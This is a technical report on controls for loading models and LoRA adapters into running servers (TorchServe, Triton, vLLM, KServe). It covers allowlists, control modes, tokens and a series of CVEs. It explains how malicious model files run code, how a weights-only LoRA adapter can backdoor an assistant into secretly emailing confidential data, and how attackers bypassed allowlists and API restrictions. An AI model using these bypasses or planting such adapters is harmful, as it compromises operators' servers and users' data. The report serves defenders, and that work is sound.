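# Controls on loading models and adapters into running AI servers: allowlists, control modes and flags

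## What is runtime model loading, and why restrict it?

A model server is a program that holds a trained machine-learning model in memory. Applications send it input, such as text or an image, over the network and get back a prediction. Kroll, a risk consultancy that reviewed one such server, gives several reasons for running the model separately from the application. The model usually needs an expensive graphics processor while the application does not, several applications may use the same model, and the model files may be too sensitive to keep on machines exposed to the web.

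Runtime loading means adding or replacing a model while the server is running. TorchServe, Triton and vLLM are open-source servers that can do this. TorchServe serves models made with the PyTorch library, NVIDIA's Triton serves models from many libraries, and vLLM specialises in large language models. KServe deploys model servers on Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers across many machines, and downloads a model before the server for that model starts. A harmful file can do the same damage whether it is loaded at start-up or later, but runtime loading gives more people more opportunities to supply one.

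### The parts of a model server

A model server's inference API returns model outputs to users, and its management API loads, unloads or changes models. TorchServe keeps the two on separate network ports, and by default both accept connections only from the machine they run on. An operator can use the calls in PyTorch's *Management API* to register or remove a model, change how many worker processes serve it, or choose which version is used by default.

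Triton and vLLM separate model loading from inference less sharply. Triton accepts model-control requests over the same protocols as inference requests. According to vLLM's *Security*, the endpoint that loads an adapter is on the same HTTP server as the chat endpoint, under the same path prefix. Anyone on the network who can reach one endpoint can therefore reach the other, unless a proxy or firewall rule prevents it.

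Servers load models from a model repository, which is a directory or storage bucket. TorchServe calls this the model store. Triton's repository can be a local disk or cloud object storage such as Amazon S3, according to AMD's *What is Triton Inference Server?*. A caller registers a model with TorchServe by giving either the name of an archive already in the model store or a web address, from which TorchServe first downloads the archive.

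A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a base language model. In an example in Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026), the base model has about half a billion weights and takes up roughly 1 GB, while the adapter has 8.8 million and takes up 35 MB. vLLM users select an adapter by name in the request, as if it were a separate model, so one copy of the base model can serve many specialised variants.

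### Why operators want to avoid restarts

The most obvious reason to load models at runtime is to avoid downtime. Triton loads new models in the background while it keeps answering requests with the old ones. When set to watch the repository for changes, it swaps in the new copy without interrupting service and keeps the old one if the new one fails to load, according to NVIDIA's *Model Management*. NVIDIA's Dynamo serving software also loads and unloads adapters without restarting its workers, according to *LoRA Adapters*.

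Another reason to load models at runtime is limited memory. AWS's multi-model endpoints with Triton start with no models in memory, and each prediction request includes the name of the archive it needs, so many models can share one machine. Runtime loading is also useful in reinforcement learning, which continually changes a model's weights in response to feedback. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* describes an option for this that replaces an adapter under the same name while requests are still running.

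These uses differ in who triggers the load. An administrator triggers a background update. On the AWS endpoints, an ordinary prediction request can load a model into memory, and vLLM has optional plugins that do the same for adapters, looking for any adapter that a request names but the server has not yet loaded. A rule that only administrators may load models does not fit such a system, so control depends mainly on the rules about where the files may come from.

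### How loading a model can run code

Many model formats can hold executable code as well as numbers. The PyTorch library's *SECURITY.md* states that "Pytorch models are programs". Code can come in with a model in at least four ways.

TorchServe's model archives (.mar files) contain weights and a handler, a Python script that converts a user's request into model input and the model's output into a reply. PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that TorchServe executes whatever Python code the archive contains, and that running the server in a container does not guarantee isolation. The code runs in worker processes. Registering a model creates no workers by default, but the caller can ask for them in the same request, so this default does not stop a caller from running the code. Workers can also read all of the server's environment variables by default, and these often include cloud credentials.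 PyTorch's *Advanced configuration* describes a setting that hides chosen variables from workers.

The weights can carry code too. PyTorch has traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in format for turning objects into bytes and back. A pickle file refers to functions and classes by name, and the program that opens the file imports them and rebuilds the objects. An attacker can write a file that names a dangerous function and has the program call it. Python's *pickle* documentation warns that such data "will execute arbitrary code during unpickling". Kroll ran its own code on TorchServe both through a Python file in the archive and through a pickle inside the weights. Reading an archive's scripts before loading it is therefore not enough to rule out malicious code.

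Triton delegates computation to components called backends, some of which run Python. A model for the Python backend is a class in a file named model.py, which the developer saves in the repository beside the weights. In the example in RBLN's *Nvidia Triton Inference Server*, one method of the class runs when Triton loads the model, before any user has sent a request, and another runs for each request. NVIDIA's *Python-based Backends* describes how several models can also share one script stored with the backend itself, so write access to the backend directory matters as much as write access to the repository. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* states that model code has the file access, credentials and network access of the process it runs in, and that Triton provides no sandbox.

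The fourth, less visible way uses the configuration file that comes with a model in the format used on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. An `auto_map` entry in that file can name Python files supplied with the model. Model developers use this for designs that the standard library does not yet support. The loading program normally imports those files only if the operator has set a flag that permits it. In one vLLM flaw listed in the security company Intruder's database, the server skipped that check, so the code could run at start-up, before the server had handled any requests.

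In all four cases, whoever can choose the model can run programs on the server. When an attacker does this over a network, the result is remote code execution.

### Adapters that contain only weights

The safetensors format removes the pickle problem because it stores only arrays of numbers, so loading an adapter in this format runs no code from the file. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the company's widely used library loads safetensors weights whenever a model has them.

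An adapter that contains no code can still change every answer the model gives. The 35 MB adapter in Red Hat's example held only weights, yet it made an assistant secretly email confidential data to an outsider. Measures against malicious code do little here. A scanner finds no dangerous function calls, a container has no malicious code to isolate, and a flag that forbids model-supplied code has no effect. The remaining defences are to control who may load an adapter and where it comes from, and to test its behaviour. Testing is hard when the bad behaviour appears only on certain subjects.

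### What each control restricts

An operator has to decide five things: whether the server can load anything once it is running, who may request loading, where the files may come from, who can write to the repository, and whether a model's own code may run. The table groups the main controls by these decisions.

| What it settles | Control | Setting as shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whether loading is possible | TorchServe: `enable_model_api` | Off |
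| | Triton: `--model-control-mode` | `none` (no changes after start-up) |
| | vLLM: `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`, together with `--enable-lora` | Off |
| Who may request it | TorchServe: management token | Required |
| | Triton: shared secret for chosen parts of the API | No secret required |
| | vLLM: `--api-key` | No key required |
| Where files may come from | TorchServe: `allowed_urls` | Any web address or local file |
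| | KServe: address formats its storage initializer accepts | Several whole types of storage |
| Who can write to the repository | Read-only mounts and file permissions | Left to the operator |
| Whether model code may run | vLLM: `--trust-remote-code` | Off |

The storage initializer is the KServe container that downloads a model before the model server starts. KServe's published default list accepts addresses by type, such as any that begin with the prefix for Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. The system uses the type to choose a downloader, but the list does not distinguish a company's own bucket from a stranger's.

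The last heading has one entry because the other two servers work differently. TorchServe needs a handler to serve a model, so its operator can only trust the archive or refuse it. Operators who compile Triton from source can leave out unneeded backends, which is the closest option to a ban on model code.

None of these controls can replace the others. A token identifies who is making a request but does not verify the file they want to load. An allowlist, which names permitted sources and refuses all others, can include a storage bucket that many employees can write to. A read-only repository does not help if the server also accepts models from the web.

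### Four kinds of failure

The right fix depends on how an unwanted model was loaded. A software update may fix one kind of failure but not another.

A bypass occurs when the operator sets a control correctly but the control fails to stop loading that it should have blocked. For example, from vLLM version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0, two of vLLM's files switched on trust in model-supplied code for parts of certain models, even when the operator had explicitly set the trust flag to false, according to *CVE-2026-27893* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. A CVE is a public identifier for one software vulnerability.

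An unsafe default means the software ships with the restriction off or the risky feature on. For example, TorchServe versions 0.1.0 to 0.8.1 would load a model from any URL unless the operator filled in the allowlist, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2023-43654*, which covers one of the flaws known as ShellTorch.

"Off by default" can describe either a safe or an unsafe product, because an allowlist that is off lets every model through, while a loading switch that is off blocks them all. TorchServe now has one of each. PyTorch's *Model API Control* explains that the server refuses to register or delete models after start-up unless the operator enables this, and gives the upload of malicious code in the form of a model as one reason. The allowlist still accepts every address by default. Kroll reported that version 0.11.1 would refuse remote models until an operator had configured the list, but TorchServe's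 configuration reference still gives the open default, and PyTorch's release notes mention only the registration switch and the tokens. The project's own documents are the better evidence. An operator who turns registration back on therefore gets an open allowlist, with only the token and the network address to restrict loading. The default is unlikely to improve, since the project no longer has active maintainers and plans no more security patches.

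In a misconfiguration, an operator, template or platform removes a protection that the software offers. AIBrix, a toolkit for running vLLM on Kubernetes, publishes one such template in *Lora Dynamic Loading*. The template turns on vLLM's runtime adapter switch, which AIBrix's own adapter feature needs, and has the server listen on all network interfaces. This is common inside a cluster and does not by itself put the server on the public internet. But unless the operator adds a network rule or an access check, any other program in the cluster that can reach the port can load an adapter. Red Hat describes a more careless case, in which teams copy a development configuration into production with the switch still on.

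Sometimes a control works, but another endpoint or file path, called an uncovered route, achieves the same result. An audit that checked only vLLM's adapter switch would miss two such routes. Turning the switch off blocks adapter loading through the usual endpoint, but the same server has a separate endpoint, `/update_weights`, which is meant for reinforcement learning and can also change the model's behaviour. It requires no API key, even when the operator has set one. The newer edition of vLLM's *Security* adds a second route, an optional gRPC service (gRPC is a protocol by which programs call one another) that has no authentication and can start weight updates where the operator has configured them.

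## Did TorchServe's URL allowlist keep untrusted models out?

TorchServe's default allowlist accepts every URL, so it kept no untrusted models out. Operators who replaced the default did get protection, although until version 0.11.0 an attacker could bypass a rule that limited loading to one local directory. Since version 0.11.1, the allowlist has mattered less than a separate setting that blocks all model registration after start-up unless the operator allows it.

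### How the list works

A client registers a model by sending a request to the `/models` path of the management API, with the archive's location in the `url` parameter. PyTorch documents local archive names and web addresses as valid locations, but the server also accepts a `file://` address, which points to a file elsewhere on its disk. Kroll (2024) registered models using `file://` addresses. TorchServe copies an archive from a web or `file://` address into the model store before loading it.

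The `allowed_urls` setting controls which addresses the server accepts. It holds one or more comma-separated regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The server refuses a request if the address in it matches none of the patterns.

According to PyTorch, the allowlist's default value is `file://.*|http(s)?://.*`. In this pattern, `.*` matches any run of characters, `|` means "or", and `(s)?` makes the letter s optional. The default therefore accepts any address that begins with `file://`, `http://` or `https://`, which covers every kind of address that registration supports.

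Operators can easily write a pattern that is wider than they intended. PyTorch's own example of a restricted list includes `https://s3.amazonaws.com/.*`. The bucket name comes after the host name in this form of address, so the pattern accepts any bucket on that host that the server can read, including one that an attacker has created with an ordinary AWS account. Kroll's example, `https://s3.amazonaws.com/targetbucket/.*`, includes the bucket name and so limits loading to the company's own storage.

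A smaller problem is that a full stop in a pattern matches any character, so both patterns also match addresses on `s3-amazonaws.com`, a different domain. Replacing each full stop in the host name with `[.]` fixes this.

An allowlist also has no effect if TorchServe never reads the file that contains it. TorchServe looks for its settings file, `config.properties`, first at the path in an environment variable, then at the path given on the command line, then in the folder where the operator started the server. If it finds no file, it uses its built-in settings, which include the open allowlist. Starting the server from the wrong folder can therefore remove the restriction.

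Environment variables normally override the configuration file, but PyTorch makes an exception for `allowed_urls` for security reasons. The server reads the list from the environment only if the file also contains `use_env_allowed_urls=true`. This stops someone who controls only the environment from loosening the list, but an operator who sets the variable and forgets the extra line still has the open default.

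### A security setting among the performance settings

PyTorch documents `allowed_urls` under "Other properties", a group it introduces as mostly for performance tuning. The entry sits between a limit on image size and the path of a storage folder. Operators securing a new server would have little reason to look for it there, and anyone who came across it while tuning a slow server would have little reason to change it.

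Katz, Lumelsky and Kaplan, researchers at the security company Oligo, criticised both this placement and the default in *Shelltorch Explained* (2024). The placement has not changed, though PyTorch now also tells operators, in its security policy, to set the list.

An open default has a practical advantage because a new user can run the documentation's first registration example without configuring an allowlist. That example loads a model from a PyTorch website with a single command, so it would also have worked with a default that permitted only that website and refused models from anywhere else.

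### What ShellTorch combined

The open allowlist would have mattered less if only administrators could reach the management API, but Katz and colleagues found that others often could. In July 2023, Oligo reported the problem to Amazon and Meta, which jointly maintained TorchServe. Oligo named the group of flaws ShellTorch.

The researchers installed TorchServe by following the official guide, with the default configuration and one of the project's samples. According to the documentation, the management API accepted connections only from the same machine, but the supplied configuration file set the listening address to 0.0.0.0, which means every network interface. The standard Docker image used the same setting, yet its start-up script printed the local address, 127.0.0.1, which a developer had hard-coded. An operator who checked the documentation and the start-up message would have wrongly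 concluded that the API was private.

The setting probably has an innocent explanation, since a program inside a container usually has to listen on more than the container's own local address before the host can pass traffic to it. Privacy then depends on how the operator maps the container's ports to the host. PyTorch's security policy now advises mapping them to local ports or to one specific address.

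TorchServe had no built-in authentication at that time, so anyone who could reach the management port could register a model. Kroll partly defends this design on the grounds that inference has to be fast and checking a credential on every request takes time. This reasoning applies to the inference API but hardly to the management API, which receives few requests and has its own port. Kroll also notes that the applications using the server usually run on other machines, which gave operators a reason to open it to the network even where it had started out private.

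The allowlist flaw is CVE-2023-43654, which affects TorchServe versions 0.1.0 to 0.8.1. The CVE record classes it as server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests to an address the attacker chooses. In many programs, SSRF is harmful because it lets the attacker reach internal systems through the server. TorchServe also saved the fetched file and could then run it as a model, which gave the attacker remote code execution.

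Katz and colleagues demonstrated this with a workflow archive, a file that links several models or processing steps into one sequence. TorchServe registers workflows through a separate path of the management API, where the open allowlist also applied. The archive contained a Python handler with the researchers' code, which the server ran. This route required no programming error in TorchServe, only the open settings.

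The researchers also found a second way to run code, this one caused by a programming error. Each workflow archive includes a specification in YAML, a text format for configuration. TorchServe read it with a Java library, SnakeYAML, in a mode that creates any Java object named in the file. This weakness, CVE-2022-1471, is similar to the one in pickle files. The harmful code runs when the server reads the specification, before any model has started.

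When TorchServe unpacked model and workflow archives, it also did not check that each file would land in the intended directory. An archive could therefore overwrite files anywhere the server had permission to write. GitLab lists the flaw as CVE-2023-48299, fixed in version 0.9.0. A URL allowlist could not have prevented this if the archive came from a permitted address, because the list checks only addresses.

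### Did version 0.8.2 fix the allowlist?

Version 0.8.2, released on 28 August 2023, fixed the YAML flaw. It kept the allowlist's default value but added a warning that appears when the server uses it.

NVD's *CVE-2023-43654 Detail* gives their reasoning, which is that the user is responsible both for configuring `allowed_urls` and for choosing the model's address. In *ShellTorch Patch Availability*, on PyTorch's developer forum, a user named Bruce objected that 0.8.2 "just does a warning" and asked whether a fuller fix was coming, to avoid patching twice. A TorchServe developer replied that the release had patched all the major issues.

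The two companies behind TorchServe both said the problem had been dealt with. AWS's *Reported TorchServe Issue (CVE-2023-43654)* (2023) told customers that version 0.8.2 resolved both numbered flaws, and a Meta spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the August patch had made Oligo's chain of attacks moot. Katz and colleagues disagreed, writing in 2024 that the request-forgery flaw remained on any server still using the default allowlist. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Python TorchServe Library* (2023) likewise described a security update for the YAML flaw but only "workaround measures" for the allowlist.

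If an operator upgraded to TorchServe 0.8.2 and changed nothing else, the server still accepted a model from any address and ran the model's Python handler. Meta's statement that the release resolved the problem is true only of the attack through YAML. The maintainers reasonably argued that accepting any address was not a vulnerability, because the registration call is meant to load a model from an address the caller supplies. Kroll, whose staff later found real errors in the same code, also thought it hard to call this design a vulnerability.

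The timing also counts against the claim. According to Oligo's timeline, Meta did not correct the management API's default address until 2 October 2023, five weeks after 0.8.2 came out. During those weeks, an operator could install the recommended version with the default configuration and still have an open management port and an open URL allowlist.

The official record gives 0.8.1 as the last affected version, so a scanner that compares version numbers will pass a server running 0.8.2 even if its allowlist is still open. An operator has to read the server's configuration to find out whether it has this weakness. The record also lists no known workaround, even though the maintainers asked users to set the allowlist.

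### How ".." got past a list that operators had set

CVE-2023-43654 was an unsafe default. Kroll later found a bypass that affected operators who had followed the advice to write their own URL allowlists.

In Kroll's example, an operator who wants to load models only from `/tmp` puts `file:///tmp/.*` on the server's list. In a file path, ".." means the parent directory, so an address can begin with `file:///tmp/` and then use ".." to reach a file elsewhere on the disk. The address still matches the pattern, because `.*` accepts any characters, including dots and slashes. The server checks only the text of the address against the pattern, but when it opens the file, the operating system follows the path to its real location outside `/tmp`.

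TorchServe's developers had anticipated this and written a separate check to reject any address containing "..". But Miggo, a security company that examined the code, found that the `downloadModel` function ran this check only after fetching the archive.

1. The attacker asks the server to register an archive at an address that fits the pattern but leads out of the permitted directory. The server copies the archive into the model store, notices the "..", and returns an error. The copy stays in the model store.
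2. The attacker sends another request that gives only the archive's file name. The server treats it as a local archive that is already in the model store. There is no address to compare with the list, so the server loads the model.

The error in the first step makes the attack harder to notice, because someone reading the responses would see a refused registration followed by an ordinary local one.

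OSV's *CVE-2024-35198* (2024) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10, but the attack Kroll demonstrated requires narrower conditions than that score suggests. The attacker has to reach the management API, and a harmful archive has to be on a disk that the server can read. Kroll used an archive in a home directory on the same machine. The advisory describes URLs in general, and a rule allowing one folder on a website could in principle fail in the same way, depending on how the website handled "..".

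Using `/tmp` also makes the example look worse than it is. On most Linux systems any local account can write to that directory, so an attacker who could put an archive on the machine could often put it in `/tmp` and would need no bypass. The flaw mattered more where only administrators could change the permitted directory, because there it defeated a rule that the operator had good reason to trust.

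The management API was again easier to reach than the documentation suggested. TorchServe also offers its inference and management calls over gRPC, on two separate ports. Kroll found that before version 0.11.0 these ports listened on every network interface, although the documentation described them as local. AWS's *Issue with PyTorch TorchServe* (2024) lists this as CVE-2024-35199. The gRPC management port has the same registration call as the HTTP one, so an operator who closed the HTTP port after reading about ShellTorch could still have left registration exposed over gRPC.

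Version 0.11.0, released in May 2024, fixed both flaws. The developers moved the check for ".." ahead of the download, and according to Miggo they added tests to confirm that a refused request leaves no file behind. The gRPC ports now accept only local connections by default. AWS lists 0.3.0 as the oldest affected version, while OSV lists 0.4.2. Both give 0.11.0 as the fix, so it is safest to treat any older release as affected.

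The fix rejects addresses that contain "..", but it does not work out where a path leads and check that the location is inside the permitted directory. A symbolic link, which is a file that redirects programs to another file, can sit inside the permitted directory and lead outside it without any ".." in the address. Neither the allowlist pattern nor the added check would be likely to catch this. The attacker would first need permission to create a link there, so this is a much smaller risk than the original flaw.

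TorchServe can also still load models by file name from its model store, which is an intended feature. It treats any file there as trusted and doesn't check it against the allowlist, so anyone who can write to that directory by other means, such as a shared drive or a careless upload script, can supply a model that bypasses the allowlist.

### Version 0.11.1 turned registration off

PyTorch released TorchServe 0.11.1 on 18 July 2024, the same day OSV published the bypass. The release changed two defaults, and both changes reduce the need for a good allowlist.

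The first change is the registration switch, `enable_model_api`. While it is off, the server loads only the models the operator names on the command line. It answers any later attempt to register or delete a model with error 405, "method not allowed". PyTorch's release notes list the same restriction for gRPC and workflows. Both extensions were needed because Kroll had found the gRPC port open and Oligo had attacked through a workflow.

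The second change requires a token with each call to the server. According to PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API*, the server creates three keys when it starts and writes them to a file, `key_file.json`, in the folder where the operator launched it. The inference key works only for predictions, and the management key works only for changes to models. The third key lets its holder replace the other two. An operator can give applications only the inference key, so that a compromised application can query models but cannot add one.

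The inference and management keys expire after 60 minutes by default. The keys in PyTorch's example have eight characters, drawn from letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. If the server picks them at random, there are about 280 trillion possible keys, so an attacker is more likely to steal a key than guess it. The obvious way to steal one is to read the key file, which model code can normally do if it runs under the same user account as the server. One harmful model could therefore get the key needed to register more.

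An operator can reverse either change in three places.

| Protection | Configuration file | Command line | Environment variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registration after start-up | `enable_model_api=true` | `--enable-model-api` | `TS_ENABLE_MODEL_API=true` |
| Token required | `disable_token_authorization=true` | `--disable-token-auth` | `TS_DISABLE_TOKEN_AUTHORIZATION=true` |

The environment variables work only if the configuration file contains `enable_envvars_config=true`. The command-line flags can only remove protections. A flag in the start command can turn registration on when the configuration file leaves it off, but according to PyTorch, no flag can turn it off when the file turns it on. An auditor should therefore check the start command and the environment as well as the configuration file.

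Operators have ordinary reasons to turn registration on and tokens off. A service that adds customers' models while it is running needs registration. Tokens expire every hour, and turning them off is simpler than writing code for each application to get new ones. In TorchServe's own README, all three quick-start commands for serving a language model disable tokens. The risk is limited if a reader copies them exactly, because none of them turns registration on and the Docker command opens only the inference port to the host. But a reader who later opens the management port and turns registration on will have a server much like those of 2023.

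### Did 0.11.1 also close the allowlist?

TorchServe's URL allowlist did not keep untrusted models out, although Kroll reported that it would. TorchServe still accepts models from all URLs by default, according to PyTorch's configuration reference and its security policy, which lists 0.11.1 as the supported version.

PyTorch's worked example of the registration switch agrees with the two reference pages. The developers start a server with the enabling flag, and it accepts a model from a web address with no mention of an allowlist. The example is weaker evidence than the reference pages because its log dates from seven weeks before the release.

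Kroll may have confused two settings. TorchServe 0.11.1 does refuse remote models by default, but because of the `enable_model_api` setting.

### Running TorchServe without a maintainer

TorchServe's last release, 0.12.0, came out on 30 September 2024. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source packages, still listed it as the latest in September 2026. The site's automated check in August 2025 recorded the code repository as archived, meaning its owners had closed it to further changes.

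The end of maintenance changes little for the flaws above, because version 0.12.0 comes after all of the fixes and operators on older versions can still install it. New flaws will be harder to fix. Oligo reported its findings in July 2023, and the maintainers corrected the YAML error on 8 August. Anyone who reports a similar error today may get no response, and publishing it would tell attackers about a weakness that no official release will remove. The YAML error came from the way TorchServe used an outside Java library, so a problem in any of its other libraries could have the same effect. Users would have to change the code and rebuild the server themselves.

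Mistakes in the documentation will probably remain too. The configuration reference still says that TorchServe has no built-in authentication, which has been false since version 0.11.1. An operator who believes it may never look for the tokens, or may mistake the resulting errors for a fault and look for a way to turn the tokens off.

How urgently an operator needs to move to another server depends on how they use TorchServe. A server that loads a fixed set of trusted archives at start-up, with registration off and the management ports closed to the network, barely uses the allowlist, though it is still exposed to any new flaw in the inference API. An operator who needs runtime loading is in a worse position, because protection then depends on a token and a list of patterns that the operator has to write correctly, both enforced by code that nobody is maintaining.

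## What do Triton's three model-control modes allow?

Triton operators restrict model loading mainly with the `--model-control-mode` option, which has three settings. In NONE mode, the default, Triton loads its whole repository at start-up and then refuses changes. In EXPLICIT mode, it loads and unloads models when a client asks. In POLL mode, it watches the repository and loads any model that appears there. Triton has no counterpart to TorchServe's URL allowlist because clients request models by name rather than by web address.

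Clients can't load models through the API in NONE mode, but they can still attack the code that reads their requests. Researchers found serious errors in that code in 2025.

### One new directory in three modes

Suppose someone copies a directory called `fraud-check` into the repository of a running Triton server. The directory holds a configuration file, weights and a script for the Python backend. Part of that script can run as soon as Triton loads the model, so the risk depends on when that happens and who can trigger it.

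In NONE mode, Triton ignores the new directory until the next restart, and a client that requests the model gets an error, according to NVIDIA. When Triton restarts in NONE mode, it tries to load every model in the repository, including `fraud-check`, although nobody has requested it. It also picks up any changes to existing models' files. Restarts are routine on Kubernetes, so an attacker who can write to the repository may not have to wait long for one.

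In EXPLICIT mode, Triton also ignores the directory at first, but it loads the model when a client sends a load request naming it. After a restart, it loads only the models listed with `--load-model`, or none if there is no list. A server with a fixed list would therefore not load `fraud-check` after a restart, whereas a server in NONE mode would. Setting `--load-model=*` removes this advantage because it loads every model.

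In EXPLICIT mode, an attacker who can write to the repository but can't reach the load API can still change the script of a model that administrators already use and wait for someone to reload it.

In POLL mode, Triton finds `fraud-check` the next time it checks the repository and loads it without any request. The operator sets the time between checks with `--repository-poll-secs`. Load requests return an error, as in NONE mode, so an attacker can't load a model through the API, but write access to the repository is enough to run code. An attacker can also add a version subdirectory to an existing model, which can change the version Triton serves by default, so users who call the same name may start getting answers from different weights.

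| Mode | `fraud-check` while the server runs | `fraud-check` after a restart | Who can introduce code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NONE | Triton ignores it | Triton loads it | Anyone who can write to the repository, at the next restart |
| EXPLICIT | Triton loads it on request | Triton loads it only if the start command lists it or uses `*` | Anyone who can use the load API, or anyone who can write to the repository once someone loads their files |
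| POLL | Triton loads it at the next check | Triton loads it | Anyone who can write to the repository |

NVIDIA advises against using POLL mode in production for reliability reasons. Triton does not coordinate its checks with whoever is copying the files, so it can try to load a half-copied directory. The temporary swap files that some text editors create can also cause a full reload of a model.

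NVIDIA recommends NONE unless the operator needs updates at runtime, and warns that the other two modes can lead to arbitrary code execution. The quick-start in Triton's README nevertheless launches the server in EXPLICIT mode.

### Sending a model inside the request

In EXPLICIT mode, a load request can carry a configuration and the model files for `fraud-check`, so the caller doesn't need a copy in the repository.

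NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 26.03* gives the format in a list of known issues. The caller supplies the configuration as JSON, a text format for structured data, and each file in base64, which encodes binary data as text. The configuration has to go in its own parameter because Triton doesn't support sending several configuration files among the others.

Triton intentionally lets users pass a model's binary file through the API instead of pointing to a path. When a user asked for this feature on GitHub, a reply said that Triton already supported it. Someone whose models are stored in a database, for example, can load them without first writing each one to a shared disk.

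The feature also lets callers of the load API do more than its name suggests. An operator might give a deployment tool access to the API, assuming the tool can only choose among approved models in the repository. But an attacker who takes over the tool can send their own model, presumably with a Python script in it, even if the repository is read-only.

A request that carries only a configuration gives the caller less power, but it can still do harm. The configuration sets how many copies of a model run at once, so a caller could ask for more than the machine's memory can hold.

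### The load API could leave the model directory

The clearest example of a flaw tied to one mode is CVE-2023-31036, a path traversal in the load API. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-31036 Detail* (2024), it affects only servers started in EXPLICIT mode, and the possible results include code execution, data tampering and loss of service. This fits NVIDIA's description of the modes, in which a server in NONE or POLL mode rejects load requests.

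NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 2.40. According to *CVE-2023-31036*, an AI-written summary of NVIDIA's bulletin on the website of the cloud security company Wiz, the release stopped the load API from reaching directories outside the model directory and let operators restrict access to the API's HTTP endpoint. The fix reached Triton's release branch on 4 December 2023.

Triton's security records are hard to compare because the software and its containers have separate version numbers. Version 2.40 of the software is in container 23.11, named after the year and month, and NVIDIA's later security records mostly use the container number. An operator running container 23.10 therefore has version 2.39 and needs the update.

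NVD's record also gives the setting as `--model-control explicit`, while NVIDIA's documentation gives it as `--model-control-mode=explicit`. A search of start-up scripts for exposed servers should include both forms.

The flaw scored 7.5 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs some access rights and has to meet conditions that are hard to arrange. It probably gave an attacker little extra on a server with the Python backend, where a caller who can load a model can already run code. It mattered more on a server without backends that run scripts, where the path traversal could let a caller with permission to load weights take control of the machine.

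For most operators, the option to restrict the endpoint was the more useful part of the release. It can keep strangers from calling the load API at all, while limiting the API to one directory prevents only one misuse of it.

### A model name that could run a command

In September 2025, NVIDIA published CVE-2025-23316, a worse flaw in the same part of the server. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23316* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes it as command injection through the model name in the model-control APIs. In command injection, a program builds an operating-system command from user-supplied text without neutralising special characters, so the operating system runs the attacker's text as a command.

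The flaw is in the Python backend and affects every version before 25.08. Its severity score of 9.8 is based on an attacker with no credentials. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation at the time, but judged that attackers could automate it.

Unlike the 2023 record, this one doesn't name a control mode. The flaw probably affected only servers in EXPLICIT mode, because that is the only mode in which Triton acts on load requests, and the faulty code is in a backend, which a refused request shouldn't reach. This assumes that Triton checks the mode before it passes the name to the backend, so operators in NONE mode had good reason to update too.

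Someone who could create directories in a POLL server's repository might have been able to give one a harmful name instead. They would have gained nothing, because they could already add a script.

The record lists both Windows and Linux. NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 25.09* lists the load and unload APIs as unsupported by the Python backend on Windows, so the danger is clearer on Linux.

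Choosing models carefully would not have protected against this flaw, because the harmful text was in the model's name. NVIDIA later added broader checks. Release 26.03 validates the model name in management requests, and *Triton Inference Server Release 26.04* lists validation during loading that follows POSIX, a family of standards for Unix-like systems.

### Shared secrets for the load API

An operator who needs EXPLICIT mode can require a secret for chosen parts of the API, using `--http-restricted-api` for HTTP and `--grpc-restricted-protocol` for gRPC. Each option takes a category of calls and the name and value of a secret. Triton refuses calls in that category unless the client sends the matching name and value. The operator can therefore leave inference open to applications and give the secret for model control only to a deployment tool.

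Triton accepts both HTTP and gRPC by default, so an operator who sets only the HTTP option leaves the gRPC route open. The same could happen with TorchServe's management ports. NVIDIA recommends turning off any protocol the deployment doesn't need.

The secret is weaker than user accounts. Everyone who holds it has the same rights, and the server can't use it to identify which person or program sent a request. Anyone who can read the start command can read the secret. gRPC traffic is unencrypted by default, so an eavesdropper on the network could also copy the secret. NVIDIA recommends turning encryption on where no gateway or proxy protects the server.

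Until recently, Triton's optional front end for requests in OpenAI's API format also leaked the secrets by writing the restriction values to its start-up log. NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 26.07* lists the removal of these values from the log. Logs often go to a central system that many employees can search, so an operator who used this front end with restrictions should change the secrets as well as update Triton.

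That front end can now load models too. Release 25.09 gave it a fixed access key and stopped it from loading models outside Triton's repository. Release 26.03 added validation of LoRA adapter paths, and release 26.04 added EXPLICIT mode and model management. Because of the last change, an operator who has restricted the ordinary HTTP and gRPC interfaces should check this one separately.

### How Vertex AI requests got around the restrictions

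Triton has extra endpoints for two managed cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's SageMaker. It can redirect a request sent to the Vertex AI endpoint to one of its ordinary API functions. If the ordinary route requires a secret and the redirected route doesn't, a client can reach that function without the secret.

NVIDIA now states that `--http-restricted-api` also applies to redirected Vertex AI requests. Release 26.03 applied the HTTP restrictions to both cloud endpoints and changed how Triton handles the redirects. NVIDIA probably added the statement because of a security bulletin it published in May 2026. The bulletin covers eight flaws, and Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server (May 2026)* (2026) lists two of them as authentication bypasses through "an alternate path or channel".

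The more serious of the two is CVE-2026-24207. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026), the official record, gives it a score of 9.8, lists code execution as a possible result and marks every version before 26.03 as affected. The type of flaw and the fixed version match the release notes, but the record doesn't mention Vertex AI or SageMaker, so its connection to those services is an inference. That inference doesn't prove that an older version is safe for an operator who uses neither service.

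If the inference is right, the restrictions did not cover this route. NVIDIA needed several releases to close such gaps. The notes for 26.04 again list better handling of Vertex AI redirects and restrictions on the SageMaker endpoint. Release 26.07 then enforced the restriction on inference in the code that handles SageMaker's multi-model endpoints, which the earlier changes had evidently missed. A third authentication bypass, CVE-2026-47481, appeared on 14 July 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 6.5 and again names code execution as a possible result. The description gives only "an alternative path or channel" as the cause, so it is unclear whether the cloud endpoints were involved.

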